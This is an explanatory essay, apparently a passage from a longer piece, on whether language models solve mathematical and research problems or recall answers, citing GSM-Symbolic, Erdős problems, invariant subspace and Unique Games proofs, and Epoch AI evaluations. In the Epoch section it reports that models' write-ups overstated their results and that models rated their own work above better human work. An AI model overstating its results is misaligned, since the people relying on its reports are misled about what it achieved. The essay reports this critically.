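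Researchers can also alter a familiar problem to test whether a model works out the answer or recalls it. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. GPT-4o's score fell by less than one percentage point, while the score of the worst-affected model, a small one, fell by about nine.

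Scores fell further when the researchers made a second change, adding a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. Several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, presumably because the numbers in such problems are nearly always needed. Scores fell by 17.5 points for o1-preview and by more than 65 points for the worst-affected model.

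These results suggest that the models of 2024 lacked a reliable, general procedure for word problems. Plain lookup can't explain the results either, because GPT-4o solved thousands of versions created after it was trained. The models seem to have learned real methods, but how they applied them depended partly on how closely a problem resembled earlier ones.

However, all these tasks are small variations on problems with known solutions. Research mathematics is a stricter test, provided someone knows for certain which problems are unsolved.

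### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, runs a website that records which of them are open. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the solutions. Weil deleted the post.

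This was entirely retrieval, and it was useful because a paper that solves a problem may describe it in different words and never mention Erdős. It also shows how easily people can mistake a found answer for a new one.

Seven months later, however, a GPT model refuted Erdős's conjecture that the number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *Archive for May, 2026* how mathematicians then built their own counterexample to another problem, directly inspired by the model's. A few days later, a team at Google DeepMind used its AlphaProof Nexus system to settle nine more Erdős problems, with proofs that the checking program Lean could verify.

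People were now using ideas from a model's output in their own work. Solutions to problems that whole fields had worked on for decades are much less likely to have already existed in some obscure paper, as the model's solutions had in October.

### An operator with no invariant subspace

The invariant subspace problem is one of these. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. If an operator stretches a plane twofold horizontally and threefold vertically, every point on the horizontal axis stays on that axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians use such subspaces to break a complicated operator into simpler pieces. Every operator on a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions has an invariant subspace besides the two trivial ones, the zero point and the whole space.

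In infinitely many dimensions the question is harder. Take the space ℓ², whose points are endless lists of complex numbers with a finite sum of squared sizes, and the shift operator:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) → (0, x₁, x₂, …)

The shift leaves no single line in place, but it sends every list that starts with 0 to another such list, so those lists form an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on this kind of space, a Hilbert space, has a closed invariant subspace that isn't trivial. (A closed subspace contains all its own limit points.)

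*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts the history of the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians proved that the answer is yes for special classes of operator in 1954 and 1973. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces, but these did not settle the Hilbert space case. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 that the answer for Hilbert space was yes, but withdrew it when other mathematicians found a gap. Enflo claimed another such proof in 2023.

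On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that gives a bounded linear operator on ℓ² with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. This settles the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every bounded linear operator on ℓ² has such a subspace, in the negative. A model that repeated the most recent claims in the literature would have answered yes.

Claude built the operator as a limit of simpler ones. Each simpler operator extends a nilpotent one, which sends every vector to zero when applied enough times. The nilpotent operators act on finite-dimensional spaces that get larger and larger. The proof then assumes that the limit has an invariant subspace and derives a contradiction.

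The paper also records that Claude read a related construction while working on the problem. The construction came from work OpenAI had published in October, which gave an operator with no hyperinvariant subspace (a subspace that every operator commuting with the original maps into itself). That result is weaker, because an operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have invariant ones. Claude read the construction on 5 November and had its own proof on 14 November.

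Copying the construction would not have been enough. OpenAI's operator consists of blocks, and projections that commute with the operator keep the blocks apart. If T is the operator and P one of these projections, then

T(Px) = P(Tx)

so T sends everything in the range of P back into that range. The range is an invariant subspace, which is exactly what a counterexample must not have. Claude instead linked copies of the same block by small perturbations. The model had found a relevant piece of recent work and changed the feature that made it unsuitable.

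A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that it is the theorem people had in mind. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) checks this by unpacking every definition in the formal statement. The statement concerns Hilbert space, so Claude did not simply repackage the Banach-space examples from the 1980s. Three separate checking programs accepted the proof, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published an explanation of the construction.

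### A new code for Unique Games

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with less explanation and stranger ideas. It concerns systems of equations such as these, in which numbers wrap around at 3, so that −1 is the same as 2:

x₁ − x₂ = 1, x₂ − x₃ = 1, x₁ − x₃ = 2

If every equation can hold at once, the system is easy to solve. Set x₁ to 0, and the first equation gives x₂ = 2, the second gives x₃ = 1, and the third also holds. But if the last equation is x₁ − x₃ = 0, no choice satisfies all three, and in a large system a few bad equations can make every value derived from them wrong. Subhash Khot conjectured that, with a large enough number in place of 3, finding an assignment that satisfies 1% of the equations is NP-hard even when some assignment satisfies 99%, which means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. The conjecture implies that many standard approximation methods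 are the best possible.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of a conjecture that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on since about 2009. Aaronson (2026), who is married to Moshkovitz, quotes Moshkovitz's first reactions in *The Mathocalypse*. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and found its citations often irrelevant. But Moshkovitz also found in it "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a recursive construction that Moshkovitz called "alien craziness".

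A code matters here because of how such proofs work. They turn a problem already known to be hard into a system of equations, replacing each of its variables with a block of new ones that should hold an encoded message. The equations then check, two entries at a time, whether the block really holds a valid encoding. Earlier attempts used two codes:

| Code | What each entry records | Entries for a 10-bit message |
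|---|---|---|
| Hadamard Code | Whether a chosen set of the message's bits adds up to an odd number | 1,024 |
| Long Code | The answer to one of all possible yes-or-no questions about the message | About 10³⁰⁸ |

A noise test compares an entry with the entry for a slightly altered question. Suppose the alteration changes each part of the question with a probability of 1%. In the Long Code, the two entries then differ 1% of the time, so a valid encoding nearly always passes. In the Hadamard Code, a change matters whenever it adds or removes an odd number of the message's 1s. For a message with 100 of them, the entries differ with probability

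(1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) / 2 ≈ 0.43

This is close to a coin toss, so the test would reject many valid encodings. The Long Code passes the noise test but is enormous, and the more compact Hadamard Code fails.

Moshkovitz then studied the proof with Khot and other specialists, and with help from GPT-6 Astra. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces a talk abstract in which Moshkovitz describes the innovation as a new code, "Hadamard with a noise test". The code has a tree structure and avoids the limitations of both older codes. Moshkovitz also found two of the proof's smaller ingredients interesting in their own right, one of them a quadratic expression that behaves as if it were linear.

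### Whether the proofs recombine old methods

A sceptic could also cite the phrase "Hadamard with a noise test". Both parts are decades old, so the model may have combined two things it had read about. Claude's counterexample likewise starts from somebody else's blocks. On this view, a model can look up the pieces of a proof even when nobody has written the whole proof before.

If the reply means that using known parts makes a result old, it implies that nothing in mathematics is new. Claude's formal proof rests on three standard axioms and a public library of earlier theorems, and so do the formal proofs that people write. The reply is a substantive claim only if it means that a specialist who knew the parts could have combined them by routine work.

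The Unique Games proof doesn't fit that description. The specialists knew both codes thoroughly and had spent years trying to use them. The obvious way to combine the codes doesn't work, as the calculation above shows, and the new code wasn't what the specialists expected to find. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof using a more natural code. OpenAI's release also included a faster way to multiply matrices, which Aaronson says takes a completely different approach from the previous record.

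The reply is stronger for other results. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been getting close to solving one of the problems in OpenAI's release, about the power of simple quantum circuits. A model also proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, which Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved within some years. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof. The human literature had evidently brought several of these problems close to a solution, and a model trained on all of it was well placed to solve them.

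A model that has all the parts of a proof still has to combine them correctly. If a proof needs 100 steps and each step offers ten plausible choices, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, and nearly all of them fail. No program could try them all, so a model that completes the proof must be choosing well along the way. A search engine ranks existing documents and has no comparable way to rank unfinished arguments by whether they will work.

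Whether an answer is new also depends on what was available to find. OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins had been circulating among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data or records of such a project, so they must rely on the company's account of what a model had seen.

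Two companies' results on the same problem give some independent evidence. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities calculated from a grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, they are

determinant = ad − bc, permanent = ad + bc

Circuits are formulas that can reuse intermediate results. Short ones exist for calculating the determinant of a large grid, and the conjecture was that none exist for the permanent. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, ignoring constants, Anthropic's proof shows a circuit for the permanent of an n × n grid needs at least about exp(log^(4/3) n) operations, while OpenAI's gives a lower bound of about exp(log^(5/4) n). Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial. If the two models had retrieved the same hidden proof, they would probably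 have arrived at the same bound.

Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson announced the proof in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and had to explain to readers who took the title literally that it was ironic. The irony is fair criticism of the parrot paper's claim that language models stitch forms together "haphazardly", because a program that did so would not get 17.4 million lines past a checker that rejects any invalid step.

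The joke does not affect the paper's main argument, which is about meaning. Lean also works on form alone, and accepts a proof about prime numbers without access to what "prime number" means. Someone who thinks that LLMs have no access to meaning can still think so, but would have to accept that a system without that access can settle questions that people who understood them could not.

### Finding an idea worth testing

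Mathematical problems have a precise question and a way to check the answer. Models do noticeably worse when they have to come up with an idea and evaluate whether it is good.

The research group Epoch AI tested this in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval, in which a model has to invent a training method that improves on existing ones as much as a recent human invention it has never seen. That invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models being tested could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

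The best attempt by the earlier models achieved 15% of the human method's gain. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the model's would have raised it to 51.5. GPT-5.6 Sol made that attempt, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report, also called *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). The models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better but did not fully match the human method, even though they already knew of it and were partly recalling it.

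One invention in one field is limited evidence for a general conclusion, and many human researchers would also fail to match a good published method in the time allowed. Epoch's other test covers more kinds of work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's routine work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

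*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, but no model met the standard for employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

The continuity view would predict that models reuse ideas, but the reuse is striking in models from the same companies, and the same few months, as the Unique Games proof. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's mathematical results came from internal models and involved a different kind of task. Noam Brown, who works at OpenAI, made a similar distinction within mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Brown as saying that "Astra isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting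 new conjectures". Brown added that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success so far. Models have since solved several of those, but posing interesting conjectures takes a different skill, choosing a question that turns out to be worth answering.

Hong observed that the models tended to rate their own output above better work by people, which may help to explain the gap. In mathematics, a proof checker rejects a bad argument however highly the model rates it, and the model can try again. A research plan has no such checker, so nothing prompts a model that overrates its first idea to try another.
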